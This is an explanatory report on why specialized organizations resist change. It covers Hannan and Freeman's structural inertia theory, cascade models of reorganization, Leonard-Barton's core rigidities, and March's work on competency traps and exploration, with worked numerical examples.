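# Structural Inertia and Core Rigidities: Why Specialized Organizations Resist Change

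## What it means for an organization to resist change

Structural inertia is how slowly an organization changes its basic features relative to how fast its surroundings change. Two American sociologists, Michael Hannan and John Freeman, set out the theory in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), using the university as one example. Instructors choose new textbooks every year as their subjects develop, and hardly anyone outside the classroom notices. Persuading a university to give up the liberal arts for vocational training is far harder, because many professors would have to retrain or leave, donors would question what they had funded, and applicants would no longer know what kind of place it was.

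### Core and peripheral features

Textbooks are a peripheral feature of a university: people can change them without raising the question of what the university is for. Its commitment to the liberal arts is a core feature. Hannan and Freeman drew the line by asking how an organization obtains money, labour and goodwill. Features on which others rely when they decide to support it belong to the core, because altering one of them reopens the bargain. They named four, which run from the most resistant to the least:

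1. stated goals, by which the organization justifies its existence and its claim on resources;
2. forms of authority, including what members owe the organization and get from it;
3. core technology, meaning the way it does its work, as fixed in equipment, buildings and skills;
4. marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning whom it serves and how it draws resources from them.

For a college these might be liberal education, government by the faculty, the seminar and the laboratory, and the recruitment of fee-paying eighteen-year-olds.

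Classifying real changes as core or peripheral takes judgement. In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, a study of American airlines from 1962 to 1985, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) counted a merger as peripheral when an airline took over a rival or a similar carrier in another market, because the combined company kept doing the same thing. They counted it as a core change when the airline bought a supplier, moved into a new product or joined an unrelated business. An earlier study of voluntary organizations, which they review, classed replacing the chief executive as peripheral.

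Hannan later gave up the fixed list. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll wrote that restricting the theory to four features "now seems unfounded", and added that researchers had not kept to the restriction in practice but had called a very wide variety of features core. They proposed instead that a change goes to the core when it sets off a long cascade of other changes. Suppose a head office adopts a new rule. Departments that complied with the old rule now break the new one, so they adjust, and their adjustments put further departments in breach. The length of the cascade depends on how densely the departments constrain one another, which they call intricacy, and on how long each takes to respond, which they call viscosity. Their example is General Motors in 1920. Alfred Sloan's plan for a decentralized company did not settle which decisions would stay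 with the divisions, and managers then had to rework product policy, coordination and finance one after another to fit it.

Both tests give the same result for the university. A new textbook changes a syllabus, while a vocational mission changes hiring, admissions, buildings and timetables, each of which forces further changes. The list classifies some features as harder to change than others, but only the definition by cascade explains why. The list is easier to use, though, because a researcher can apply it from a trade directory without mapping who constrains whom, and most of the statistical evidence rests on it or a variant of it.

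### Organizations, populations and death rates

In this report, an organization is a group of people that has a stated purpose, has rules about who belongs and who decides, and survives the departure of any one member. Much of its work consists of routines, which are patterns of collective activity that members can repeat without redesigning them, such as running payroll, handing over between nursing shifts or marking an exam. An organization specializes when it limits itself to a narrow range of clients, products or methods. Kelly and Amburgey apply the word to clients and products, so an airline moves from specialism to generalism when it starts serving a broader range of markets. Specialization matters for inertia because a specialist's routines, skills and equipment all suit one kind of work, and less of this can be reused for another kind.

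*Explaining Development and Change in Organizations* (Van de Ven and Poole, 1995) defines change in an organization as an observed difference over time in its form, quality or state. A population of organizations can change without any of its members changing. For example, a region might have a hundred printing firms that all use letterpress and, thirty years later, a hundred that all use offset. Every firm may have bought new presses and retrained its staff. This is adaptation, in which existing organizations alter themselves. Alternatively, every letterpress firm may have closed, and new founders who had never owned a letterpress may have taken over the trade. This is selection, in which the population changes because some organizations die and others start. Counts of the region's printers at the beginning and end would be the same in both cases. To distinguish between them, researchers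 need the history of each firm, so they spend years assembling registers of foundings, changes and closures.

In *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, Astley and Van de Ven (1983) identified the choice between these explanations as one of six debates that divided the study of organizations. Their chart of the field describes the manager's role under natural selection as "inactive". In this view, the environment has niches, and organizations that do not happen to fit one disappear. Few researchers now hold such a pure version of this position. Kelly and Amburgey describe a shift during the 1980s from early studies, which assumed that most change came through foundings and failures, to later ones that gave equal weight to changes by existing organizations.

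Selection works through the death rate, the chance that a surviving organization will cease to exist in a given period. The United Kingdom's business register held about 2.76 million businesses and recorded 285,245 deaths in 2025, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026), a death rate of roughly 10 per cent a year. Because the rate applies only to survivors, a thousand firms facing it would shrink to 900 after one year and 810 after two. Such rates become informative when compared across groups. In 2024 the West Midlands lost 10.6 per cent of its businesses and Northern Ireland lost 7.3 per cent, according to official figures reported in TheIndustry.fashion's *Rate of business closures in the UK falls to lowest level* (2025). Researchers who study inertia similarly compare the death rates of organizations that changed their core with those of organizations that did not.

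Death rates depend on what counts as a death, and sources define it differently. The British statistical office, the ONS, strikes a business off when its turnover and employment have been zero for several periods, or when it learns that the business has stopped trading (*Business demography, quarterly, UK*, 2026). Kelly and Amburgey also count an airline as a failure if another company acquired and absorbed it. Their data would therefore include a healthy airline sold at a good price among the failures, along with a bankrupt one. If a change of strategy makes a company more attractive to buyers, this definition will make the change look dangerous.

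### Three questions that often run together

"Organizations cannot change" may mean that their leaders seldom try, that they try and fail, or that they succeed and the organization dies. Each claim needs its own evidence, on how often organizations try to change their core, how often they succeed, and how trying affects their survival.

In a hypothetical group of a hundred organizations, twenty attempt a core change and ten of those complete it. Within five years, six of the twenty have died, compared with eight of the eighty that left their core alone. Attempts are therefore fairly uncommon (20 per cent), half of them succeed, and the death rate is three times as high among organizations that tried (30 per cent against 10). TheQ statement that "only a tenth of these organizations changed" combines the attempt and completion rates and omits the death rate. The change did not necessarily cause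 the additional deaths, since organizations in trouble have more reason to attempt one.

Kelly and Amburgey separated the first question from the third more clearly than their predecessors had. They estimated the probability that an airline would change its strategy and, in a separate analysis, the probability that it would fail, and they described their study as the first to test both. The second question, whether attempted changes are completed, is the hardest to study with such data. A list of completed changes omits plans that a board approved but the workforce quietly abandoned, so a low count may reflect few attempts or many failed ones. Distinguishing between the two requires company histories.

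Studies disagree on whether organizations are more likely to make core changes when their environment shifts. Kelly and Amburgey review two studies of organizations in Toronto. Singh, Tucker and Meinhard (1988) followed 389 voluntary organizations from 1970 to 1982 and found more core changes during two periods of new legislation. Baum (1990) followed 756 day care centres from 1971 to 1989 and found fewer core changes when the cost of capital to small businesses rose. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that the results may differ because one study marked off periods of several years and the other used annual measurements. A simpler explanation, at least as plausible, is that new laws can give an organization a reason to change, whereas more expensive credit leaves it less able to pay for change.

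The university example is less secure than it looks. Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, examined 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States between 1971 and 1986, while students' preferences were moving away from what these colleges taught. Many of the colleges made the supposedly difficult change to a more vocational or professional curriculum, and local economic and demographic conditions strongly predicted which ones did. The colleges grew less alike over the period, and in general they did not copy their most prestigious counterparts. The curriculum changes never had negative effects on enrolment or survival, and often had positive ones.

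Kraatz and Zajac presented these findings as a challenge to a neighbouring theory, the new institutionalism, which holds that organizations keep to what their field regards as proper. The findings are also evidence against the easy version of Hannan and Freeman's illustration, on the first and third questions, but weaker evidence against the strict version. A college that adds a business degree beside its English degree has changed its curriculum and perhaps its clientele, but it has not renounced liberal education as its stated goal, the feature Hannan and Freeman thought most resistant to change. Reasonable people differ on how much vocational teaching a college can take on before its goal has changed, and therefore on whether these colleges changed their core.

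### When resistance is useful

Whether an organization is inert depends on how fast its environment changes. Hannan and Freeman call inertia high when the speed of reorganization is "much lower than the rate at which environmental conditions change". A brewery that needs five years to change its core is inert if drinkers' tastes change every two years, but not if they change every thirty. This makes the idea hard to test. Kelly and Amburgey remark that measuring rates of environmental change takes substantial work, and they settled for studying what airlines did around one large, abrupt environmental change.

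A faster response to change is not always better. Suppose a research institute needs nine months to reorganize, during which its staff learn new methods, rewrite job descriptions and finish little. If conditions shift once a decade, nine months is a small part of the time between shifts. If they shift once a year and the institute reorganizes each time, it works normally for only three months in twelve. If they shift every six months, it never completes a reorganization, and each new structure is out of date before anyone has used it. Hannan and Freeman wrote that organizations that reorganize often "may produce very little and have slight chances of survival". Hannan and colleagues later gave a more exact account, in which departments busy reorganizing miss opportunities, the organization's resources shrink, and its death rate rises.

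Resistance protects an organization when a shift is brief, later reverses, or would do more damage to follow than to ignore. It does harm when the shift is large and lasting and the old work loses its value. People inside the organization usually have to decide whether to change before they know which kind of shift they face.

### Six explanations

Hannan and colleagues sort the processes that delay change into four kinds: structural, such as the cascades described above; institutional, where people attach moral weight to existing arrangements; political, where groups defend their interests; and learning, where past results influence later choices. They expect any major change to set off several of these at once. Research on resistance has nonetheless developed in separate schools, each focused on part of the problem.

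Hannan and Freeman's selection view mainly concerns survival, and holds that environments favour reliable organizations, which are hard to change. The capability view mainly concerns whether attempts at change succeed, and traces failures to the skills, systems and values that made the organization good at its earlier work. The founding view holds that choices made in a short early period persist long after the reasons for them have gone, which would explain why many changes are never attempted. The identity view also mainly concerns whether change is attempted. It holds that members and outsiders come to treat certain features as what the organization is, so people oppose proposals that threaten those features, or never make them. The episodic view concerns when attempts happen, and holds that organizations make small adjustments for long periods and then alter most of their core features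 together in a short upheaval. *Organizational Change and Development* (Weick and Quinn, 1999) contrasts this pattern with continuous change. Finally, the adaptation view holds that an organization can learn to change by practice, as it learns anything else, and so raise the odds that an attempt succeeds.

Astley and Van de Ven argued that rival theories can describe the same organization quite differently without contradicting one another, and Van de Ven and Poole repeated the argument twelve years later. This is true of several of these views. A company may rarely attempt a core change because of how its founders set it up, and then botch the one attempt it makes because its engineers are skilled at something else. The argument fails where two views give opposite answers to the same question. Evidence that core changes raise the death rate even among organizations with long practice in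 making them would count against the adaptation view, while evidence that practice removes the danger would mean the selection view needs amending.

Most of the evidence comes from firms, such as airlines, savings banks and makers of film and cameras. The Toronto voluntary organizations and the American colleges are not firms, and the colleges fit the theory badly. Firms have customers who can leave and accounts that show a loss. Organizations funded by grants or donations may not have either signal in the same form, so extending the findings to them, including to small AI safety research groups, requires a separate argument.

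## The selection view: reliable organizations are hard to change

In the mid-1970s, most scholars explained an organization's structure by the decisions of its managers, who watched the environment and adjusted to it. Michael Hannan doubted that organizations were so easy to reshape, because so many of them failed. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) feature on his work, this led him to look for other models, which he found in the ecology of animal populations. *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (Hannan and Freeman, 1977) proposed that researchers study competition and selection among organizations, because individual organizations faced such strong pressures against changing. Hannan and Freeman granted that leaders make plans and that organizations adjust, but they doubted that adjustment could account for most of the variety among organizations.

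### Inertia as an assumption

The 1977 article listed obstacles to change both inside and outside the organization. Inside, managers cannot easily move plant, equipment and specialist staff to a different task, and they see only part of what their own departments do. Any new structure redistributes budgets, so the departments that stand to lose resist at once, while the benefits go to the whole organization and arrive years later. Once members have agreed on how to do things, opponents of a change can appeal to shared principles, and some options never come up for discussion. Hannan and Freeman remarked, for example, that few research universities would seriously consider giving up teaching in response to a fall in student numbers.

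Outside the organization, laws and taxes make some markets expensive to enter, and governments sometimes forbid firms to leave other markets. Information about the environment is most expensive when conditions are unstable, which is when leaders most need it. An organization that has won public approval for one activity risks losing it by taking up another. Finally, a strategy that would benefit a single organization may fail once all its rivals adopt it.

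Each of these obstacles is believable, but listing them does not show that they outweigh the reasons for change. AcaWiki's short online summary, *The population ecology of organizations*, points out that the article contained no empirical evidence. The article argued that if inertia is strong, selection matters more than adaptation. Anyone who thought organizations were flexible could reject that premise and disregard the conclusion.

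### Inertia as a result

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (American Sociological Review, 1984), Hannan and Freeman argued that selection produces inertia, which they had previously assumed in order to justify studying selection. They derived the claim from assumptions about what clients, investors and members want from an organization.

Informal groups can do many of the things that formal organizations do, often more cheaply. A few skilled neighbours can build a house, and relatives can nurse an invalid. Hannan and Freeman thought that formal organizations have the advantage of being more reliable and more accountable. A reliable organization repeatedly delivers the same quality on time. An accountable one can document how it spent its money and reconstruct the rules and decisions behind what it did. When the future is uncertain, people may prefer a reliable supplier to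 a more efficient one. Hannan and Freeman expected the demand for accountability to be strongest when an organization's products are largely information or symbols (as in education), when much is at risk (as in medicine), when people deal with the organization for years, and when its purposes are political. Organizations that fall short lose clients and backers, and more of them die, so selection favours reliability and accountability.

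To be reliable and accountable, an organization must reproduce its structure from day to day. A dialysis clinic can promise safe treatment on Thursday because its nurses, technicians and doctors will have the same duties as on Tuesday and check the machines in the same order. If the staff had to renegotiate every morning who reads the blood results, the clinic could not make that promise or explain a failure afterwards.

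The last assumption is that whatever makes a structure reproducible also makes it hard to change. Hannan and Freeman described organizations as reproducing themselves through routines and institutionalization. Routines make change hard because staff practised in one sequence of tasks find it difficult to do them in another way. Institutionalization means that people come to take a structure for granted or value it for its own sake. This saves effort, because nobody has to keep arguing for the arrangements, but it turns a technical question about structure into a moral and political one.

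Hannan and Freeman wrote that trying to redesign an organization built on moral commitment is likely to provoke collective opposition on moral grounds. Even when the opponents lose, they delay the change. The ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's, for example, had a rule that limited the highest salary to a fixed multiple of the lowest. When managers proposed to relax it, many in the company objected strongly. The rule expressed what the company stood for, whereas in an ordinary firm the pay scale is a matter for managers and accountants.

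Together, these assumptions give Theorem 1, which states that selection in modern societies favours organizations whose structures have high inertia. Selection can favour inertia even if nobody wants it, because it comes with the reliability that clients do want.

The step from reproducibility to resistance is the easiest to dispute. An organization might have a well-practised routine for changing its other routines, in which case reproducing its structure would include reproducing its ability to change. The adaptation view develops this possibility. The first assumption can fail too. A fashion house or an experimental theatre sells novelty and might lose customers by being too predictable. But suppliers still want to be paid on time and audiences still want the doors to open at the advertised hour, so the pressure for reliability would apply to only some parts of the organization. Theorem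 1 is most convincing where a failure is serious and outsiders find it hard to judge the work.

### The speed of new rivals

In their 1984 article, Hannan and Freeman compared the speed of reorganization with the speed of environmental change and with the speed at which founders can build new organizations. Suppose an established bank needs three years to create a division for online lending. If a newcomer needs five years to obtain a licence, raise capital and hire staff, the bank will reach the new customers first. Then the government simplifies licensing, and a newcomer can open within eight months. The bank still needs three years, so it will now reach those customers more than two years after the newcomer. Although nothing inside the bank has changed, its inertia has increased by Hannan and Freeman's definition, because founders can take up new opportunities before it finishes reorganizing.

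The speed and cost of founding new organizations also affect how an industry changes. Where founding is slow and expensive, most change has to come from existing organizations, however clumsy they are. Where it is quick, new entrants can introduce a new structure while established organizations are still debating it, so more of the change comes through selection.

### Why reorganizing is dangerous

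If selection favours organizations that seldom alter their structure, attempts to reorganize should increase death rates (Theorem 4). The theorem follows from the assumption that an organization becomes less reliable while it reorganizes. Staff have stopped following the old routines but have not yet mastered the new ones, so deliveries are late, for example, and nobody is sure who may approve a refund. Because the theorem concerns attempts, it also covers organizations that abandon a reorganization halfway, after going through much of the disruption.

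Hannan and Freeman also argued that the danger continues after the new structure is in place. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had argued that new organizations suffer from a liability of newness, a higher death rate than established ones. Their members are still learning their roles and have to trust strangers, and the organizations lack steady customers. A thoroughly reorganized organization faces many of the same difficulties, so Hannan and Freeman proposed that reorganization resets its age to zero for calculating its death rate.

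They wrote the death rate as a function of age:

death rate = a + b·exp(−c·age)

Here a is the rate that remains when an organization is old, b is the extra danger at founding, and c determines how fast the extra danger fades. The term exp(−c·age) equals 1 at age 0 and shrinks towards 0 as the organization ages.

An invented example with a = 0.03, b = 0.15 and c = 0.5 per year shows what the reset implies. A new organization's death rate is 0.18 a year and falls to about 0.04 by age five. The environment then shifts, and the old structure no longer suits it. For organizations that keep that structure, a rises to 0.12. Those that reorganize keep a at 0.03 but go back to age zero. The share that survives a period is the exponential of minus the total death rate over that period. For organizations that don't reorganize, the total over the first year after the shift is about 0.13, so the share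 that survives is exp(−0.13), or about 0.88.

| | Keeps the old structure | Reorganizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate just after the shift | 0.13 a year | 0.18 a year |
| Still alive after one year | 88% | 86% |
| Still alive after five years | 54% | 65% |

Up to about 22 months after the shift, a smaller share of the reorganized group has survived than of the other group. After that, a larger share has. The reorganization therefore appears to have hurt survival if survivors are counted after one year, and to have helped it if they are counted after five. Theorem 4 does not imply that leaders should never reorganize, because the danger comes early, while the harm from a badly suited structure continues for as long as the organization keeps it.

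The example assumes that reorganization is instantaneous and that every organization survives it. If more than about 18 per cent died in the process, the advantage after five years would disappear. The result also depends on how severe the shift is. If a had risen only to 0.06 for organizations that kept the old structure, 72 per cent of them would have survived another five years, and reorganizing would have been the worse choice over that period.

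A complete reset is an extreme assumption, because a reorganized company usually keeps its name, its cash, its premises and many of its customers, none of which a new company has. If reorganization set the age back only to two years, 93 per cent of the reorganized group would survive the first year and 78 per cent would survive five years, so change would be the safer course almost from the start. How much of an organization's past survives a reorganization has to be measured, since it cannot be derived from the formula, and it may well differ between a change of product and a change of purpose.

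### Complexity and cascades

The 1984 article also contained Theorem 5: "Complexity increases the risk of death due to reorganization." Hannan and Freeman used "complexity" to mean the pattern of links among an organization's parts. Following the economist Herbert Simon, they called a structure simple when its units are nested inside one another, so that a disturbance in one unit mostly stays there. In a complex structure, an adjustment in one unit disturbs others, so the reorganization takes longer. The theorem follows from their assumption that the death rate keeps rising for as long as a reorganization lasts.

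Nineteen years later Hannan and colleagues derived this assumption from their model of cascades. The model starts from a map of which departments constrain which, and a probability that a change in one puts a department below it in breach of the new rules. The expected number of breaches after a change is a sum over every route down from the department where it began. A one-step route adds the probability to the total, a two-step route adds its square, and so on.

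For example, an organization might have a head office and two departments, A and B, where a change in one unit has a 0.5 probability of causing a breach in each unit it constrains, and each breach takes three months to repair. In a flat structure, the head office constrains A and B separately, so a change at the head office causes an expected 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 breach, or three months of repair work. In a chain, the head office constrains A and A constrains B, so the expected number of breaches is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. In a tangled structure, the head office constrains both departments and A also constrains B, so the expected number is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. In the model, an organization's intricacy is the average of these figures over all its units, assuming a change is equally likely to begin in any of them.

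| Structure | Repair work if the head office starts the change | Average over all three starting points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 3 months | 1 month |
| Chain | 2.25 months | 1.25 months |
| Tangled | 3.75 months | 1.75 months |

These are months of departmental work, so if two departments spend the same month on repairs, that counts as two months. Hannan and colleagues write that the top unit of a chain is more central than the top unit of a flat structure, but their formula gives the opposite result for three units whenever the probability is below one. This mistake doesn't affect their theorem, which uses the average, and on average the chain does produce more repair work.

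In the model, departments busy with repair work miss opportunities, which raises the organization's death rate. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive told the units involved to "keep the plane flying", alluding to early pilots who became so absorbed in a warning light that they stopped flying the aircraft. The model's final theorem is that the increase in the death rate grows with intricacy multiplied by viscosity (three months per breach in the example). A tangled organization that adjusts quickly may therefore be in no more danger than a simple one that adjusts slowly.

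If cascades are what make change dangerous, redrawing an organization chart can be as dangerous as changing the organization's purpose. Hannan and Freeman's earlier theory held that charts were fairly easy to change, because redrawing them raises few questions about what an organization is. In 1999 Xerox merged 36 administrative centres that handled billing into three, and at the same time regrouped 15,000 sales staff by the customer's industry instead of by territory. It had not altered its stated goals, and it still sold copiers to businesses. Billing errors multiplied, and sales staff spent their time correcting them instead of learning their new roles and meeting buyers they did not know. Sales fell, and within 18 months the company had removed its recently appointed chief executive. The reorganization was not the only cause, since strong new competitors entered Xerox's most profitable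 line in the same period.

General Motors is harder to explain with the model. Its 1920 reorganization set off the kind of cascade that should endanger a firm, yet the company went on to dominate the American car industry. Hannan and colleagues respond by citing Alfred Sloan's remark that its rivals, including Henry Ford, had also made large mistakes. They add that the market was growing so fast that the main competitors were probably all suffering from reorganization at once. That may be right, but they give no measurements of how long Ford or the others spent reorganizing. Without such measurements, the same explanation could be given for any company that reorganized and prospered.

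The timing of deaths is also a problem for the model, which implies that the danger rises throughout a reorganization. Studies usually find, as Hannan and colleagues acknowledge, that the death rate jumps when an organization makes a change and then falls. They suggest that the design of the studies may be responsible, since researchers typically record the date of one change and know neither what followed from it nor when the reorganization ended. A researcher who mistook the last step of a cascade for the first would see only the decline. The 1984 theory, in which change resets an organization's age, predicts a jump followed by a fall without any such explanation. The two accounts are compatible if the danger rises during a reorganization and declines after it, but checking this would take far more work than consulting a trade register, because someone would have to follow the successive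 changes inside many organizations.

### How strong is selection?

James March, an American organization theorist, objected in 1981 to the view that organizations resist change. He argued that they change continually and without drama, because most people in them pay attention to their jobs and surroundings and respond sensibly, but that leaders cannot make an organization change in whatever direction they choose.

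Hannan and Freeman replied in 1984 that inertia is relative to how fast the environment changes, so an organization could change something every week, as March described, and still fall behind. They also limited their claims to an organization's core, and much of what March had in mind, such as a revised form or a better way of scheduling deliveries, would count as peripheral.

The reply removes the contradiction, but if researchers may call a feature peripheral because it turned out to be easy to change, no observed change will count against the theory. They need to decide what belongs to the core before they look at what changed, and they need some measure of how fast the environment was moving. The liberal arts colleges that took up vocational teaching show how much the result depends on what researchers count as core. March's position has a similar weakness, since an observer who counts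 every small adjustment as change will find it everywhere.

Hannan and Freeman qualified Theorem 1 by noting that selection may favour inert organizations and yet be too weak to make most organizations inert. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved a formal version of the theorem, that the median level of inertia rises over time, but only for a closed population, which no new organizations enter. They also showed that selection for inertia is stronger where organizations are more intricate and where their structure is more opaque, meaning that the people who start a change cannot foresee which other departments it will affect. Opacity leads them to begin reorganizations that they would have avoided had they known the consequences. In the model, a culture that forbids more kinds of structure weakens selection for inertia, which is less intuitive because such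 a culture also prolongs any reorganization that does begin.

An invented population shows why the restriction matters. It starts with fifty rigid organizations and fifty flexible ones, none of which becomes more or less rigid. If 5 per cent of the rigid ones and 15 per cent of the flexible ones die each year, about 30 rigid and 10 flexible organizations will remain after ten years, and the rigid share will have risen from half to three quarters. If the flexible death rate is 6 per cent and the rigid rate is still 5 per cent, the rigid share will be only 53 per cent after ten years. Selection favours rigidity in both cases, but its effect would be hard to notice in the second.

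The share of rigid organizations also depends on new entrants. Suppose founders keep adding two flexible organizations for every rigid one. If 5 per cent of rigid organizations and 15 per cent of flexible ones die each year, the rigid share eventually settles at 60 per cent. If the death rate of flexible organizations is 6 per cent instead, the rigid share settles at about 38 per cent, so most organizations remain flexible even though the flexible ones die faster. Whether a real population consists mainly of inert organizations therefore depends on the size of the gap in death rates and on the kind of organization founders build, neither of which follows from Theorem 1.

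## The capability view: strengths that become rigidities

According to the capability view, a rich, well-run company often handles an unfamiliar product badly because its people, equipment and habits suit its old work too closely. Hannan and Freeman's theorems don't explain this, since they concern the odds that an organization survives a change.

Dorothy Leonard-Barton of Harvard Business School made this argument in a 1992 article. The article reappeared as a book chapter under her later publishing name, Dorothy Leonard, in *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (Leonard, 2011). Her evidence was twenty case studies of projects to develop new products or production processes at five firms. AcaWiki's online summary, *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, lists the firms as Ford, Chaparral Steel, Hewlett-Packard and two that she did not name.

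### Four parts of a capability

A core capability is the combination of skills, technical systems, managerial systems and values that sets an organization apart. Skills are what its people know how to do. Technical systems hold knowledge in equipment, software and written procedures. Managerial systems, such as pay, promotion and approval rules, steer people towards some kinds of work and away from others. Values determine which kinds of knowledge and work people respect.

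A hypothetical company shows how each part can help one project and hinder another. The company makes mechanical laboratory balances, is known for their accuracy, and has started a project to build a cheap electronic balance.

| Part of the capability | In a new mechanical balance | In the electronic balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills: master machinists | They notice wear that no rival would notice | None of them can judge a sensor engineer's work |
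| Technical systems: a test rig built over thirty years | It finds a faulty pivot within an hour | It cannot detect a drifting sensor |
| Managerial systems: 18 months of durability tests before any launch | Customers almost never return a balance | The chips are out of date before the product is on sale |
| Values: accuracy matters more than price | Staff check their own work without supervision | Staff think a cheap balance unworthy of the company's name |

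The test rig that speeds up one project is useless to the other, even though the company has not neglected anything. This is what Leonard meant by a core rigidity. In a passage that the Open University's *Core rigidities* reproduces, she wrote that a firm's strengths are "also – simultaneously – its weaknesses". She attributed this to specialization. Since no company can be good at everything, years of decisions had built up one kind of knowledge at the expense of others.

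According to the same passage, the weakness can appear in two ways. The business environment may change, as when laboratories start buying electronic balances, or the system may decay into "mindless routine" while the environment stays the same. Suppose the balance maker introduced its 18-month test because an alloy cracked, and stopped using that alloy twenty years ago. The test now delays every product for no benefit. Hannan and Freeman's definition of inertia would not cover this case, because it is relative to the environment.

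### Why values are hard to change

Earlier writers had treated capabilities as bundles of skills, technical systems and managerial systems. Leonard argued that all three are deeply rooted in values, which those writers had often overlooked. If she is right, changing the three may achieve little if the values stay the same. The balance maker can buy a sensor rig in a month and hire electronics engineers within a year. But if everyone still ranks machinists above them, the new engineers will lose most arguments about design, and a bonus for early launches will look like a reward for careless work. Similarly, people at Ben & Jerry's defended the salary rule as a value, although it was formally a managerial system.

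Strong values need not favour the old work, though. Leonard-Barton's *The Factory as a Learning Laboratory* (MIT Sloan Management Review) described factories that treat contributing to knowledge as a key criterion for every activity. She thought their managerial practices and values mattered more than the knowledge in their machines and staff, because the practices and values kept renewing that knowledge. A company that prizes experiments may therefore find it easier to acquire new skills than one that prizes a particular craft.

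It is hard for the manager of a new project to draw on the company's strengths without taking on the habits that come with them. Leonard thought such projects could also help the rest of the company by showing that change is needed and going first. For example, when the manager of the electronic balance asks for an exemption from the durability test, the directors may have to justify a rule that nobody has questioned for years. Some companies instead put unfamiliar work in a separate unit, which frees the project from the rule but also means the directors don't have to justify it.

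### Competency traps

Ordinary learning is enough to keep an organization using an inferior procedure. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, pointed out that organizations learn which procedures to use and also get better at the ones they use. An office that settles on one software package becomes quick with it, so the package compares well with alternatives that nobody has practised. A competency trap forms when good results with an inferior procedure keep an organization from gaining enough experience with a superior one to make it worth using.

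Suppose a practised method yields 10 each time an organization uses it. A new method yields 6 at first and gains 1 with each use, up to a maximum of 15.

| Number of uses | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yield of the new method on that use | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Total from the new method | 6 | 30 | 40 | 51 | 90 | 105 | 255 |
| Total from the practised method | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 200 |

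An organization that always picks the method with the higher immediate yield compares 10 with 6 and keeps the practised one. Because it never uses the new method, the comparison never changes and it never switches. If it had switched, the new method's total yield would have caught up at the ninth use and been well ahead by the twentieth. The organization would never have been more than 10 behind, the yield of one use of the practised method.

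A pilot project may not help. The new method averages 8 over its first five uses, so a manager who judges the pilot by its average will close it. To avoid this, the manager would have to look at the trend or wait until the ninth use, when the average reaches 10.

Staying with the old method is sometimes correct. If the organization needs only eight more uses, the practised method yields 80 in total and the new one 76. The speed of learning also matters. If the new method gained 3 with each use, its total would be ahead by the fourth. Levitt and March similarly concluded that a trap is less likely when an organization improves quickly at a new routine, and more likely when it chooses quickly among alternatives, settling on whatever has worked best so far.

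They also thought that an old routine was unlikely to last if the new one had much greater potential, but somebody has to know about that potential. In the example, raising the maximum from 15 to 50 would make no difference to an organization that looks only at the next yield. It might learn about the higher maximum by watching a rival.

Organizations seldom know in advance whether a new method will improve. Suppose twenty uses remain, and the new method may either follow the path in the table or never rise above 6. If the organization can tell which after two uses and return to the old method, a failed trial loses 8 and a successful one gains 55, so a trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about one in eight. If results are so erratic that it needs nine uses to tell, a failed trial loses 36, and the chance of success must be above about 40 per cent. When feedback is poor,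 an organization can therefore be right to keep its old method, even if it looks trapped.

### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described a more general form of the problem. Exploitation is the use and refinement of what an organization already knows, and exploration is the search for something new. The two compete for the same money and attention. An organization that only explores has many undeveloped ideas but no particular strength, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method. March expected learning to favour exploitation because its returns are more certain, arrive sooner, and go to people closer to the work.

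He then simulated an organization in which people learn from shared beliefs and the shared beliefs change in response to what people think. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of 50 people starts with a random opinion on every fact, which may be 1, −1 or no opinion. The organization also has a "code", its body of official belief, which starts with no opinions. In each period two things happen:

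1. Where the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts the code's opinion with a fixed probability, the rate of socialization.
2. The code moves towards the majority opinion among the people who are right about more facts than it is. The larger the majority, the more likely the move.

March ran each version 80 times. If membership and reality stay fixed, everyone eventually agrees with the code, whether or not it is right, and learning stops. The organization ends up knowing more when socialization is slow, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and fast socialization removes the disagreement too soon. The best results came from a code that learned quickly from people who were slow to conform.

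A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average rate of socialization. Before everyone agreed, the fast learners gained most from improvements that came mainly from the slow learners, so no individual had an obvious reason to learn slowly.

In another version, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period, so about three of the thirty reversed every five periods. With fixed membership, the code became more accurate for a while and then deteriorated until it was no better than guessing. When each person had a 10 per cent chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random opinions, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because their opinions were different. March noted that recruiting people who already agreed with the code would greatly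 reduce the benefit. Where socialization was slow, however, more turnover left the code less accurate after twenty periods.

Nobody in the simulation has a department to defend or expensive equipment to write off, so agreement alone can make an organization rigid. The effect could be stronger or weaker in real organizations, because two of the model's assumptions are unrealistic. March's simulated people never observe reality directly, which makes learning harder for them than for managers in a real company, who can see unsold stock in the warehouse. But the code can always identify the people who know more than it does, which makes learning easier than in real organizations, where those people are hard to identify.

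### Reliable, but rarely the best

The same article bears on Hannan and Freeman's claim that selection favors reliability. March observed that experience often makes performance both better on average and less variable, and that the lower variability can reduce an organization's chance of coming first among many competitors.

Suppose 101 organizations have yearly results that are independent draws from the same bell curve. Each has a 1 in 101 chance of being the best and the same chance of being the worst. If one of them raises its average by half a standard deviation and halves the spread of its results, it has almost no chance of being the worst, but its chance of being the best falls to about 1 in 1,800 because it now hardly ever has an exceptional year.

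Selection will therefore favour practised, predictable organizations where only the worst performers fail. Where most of the reward goes to whoever comes first, as in a race for a patent, an organization may need the variability that practice removes. March found that a better average is always an advantage against a single competitor, but that variability matters more as the number of competitors grows.

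### Which innovations hurt established firms

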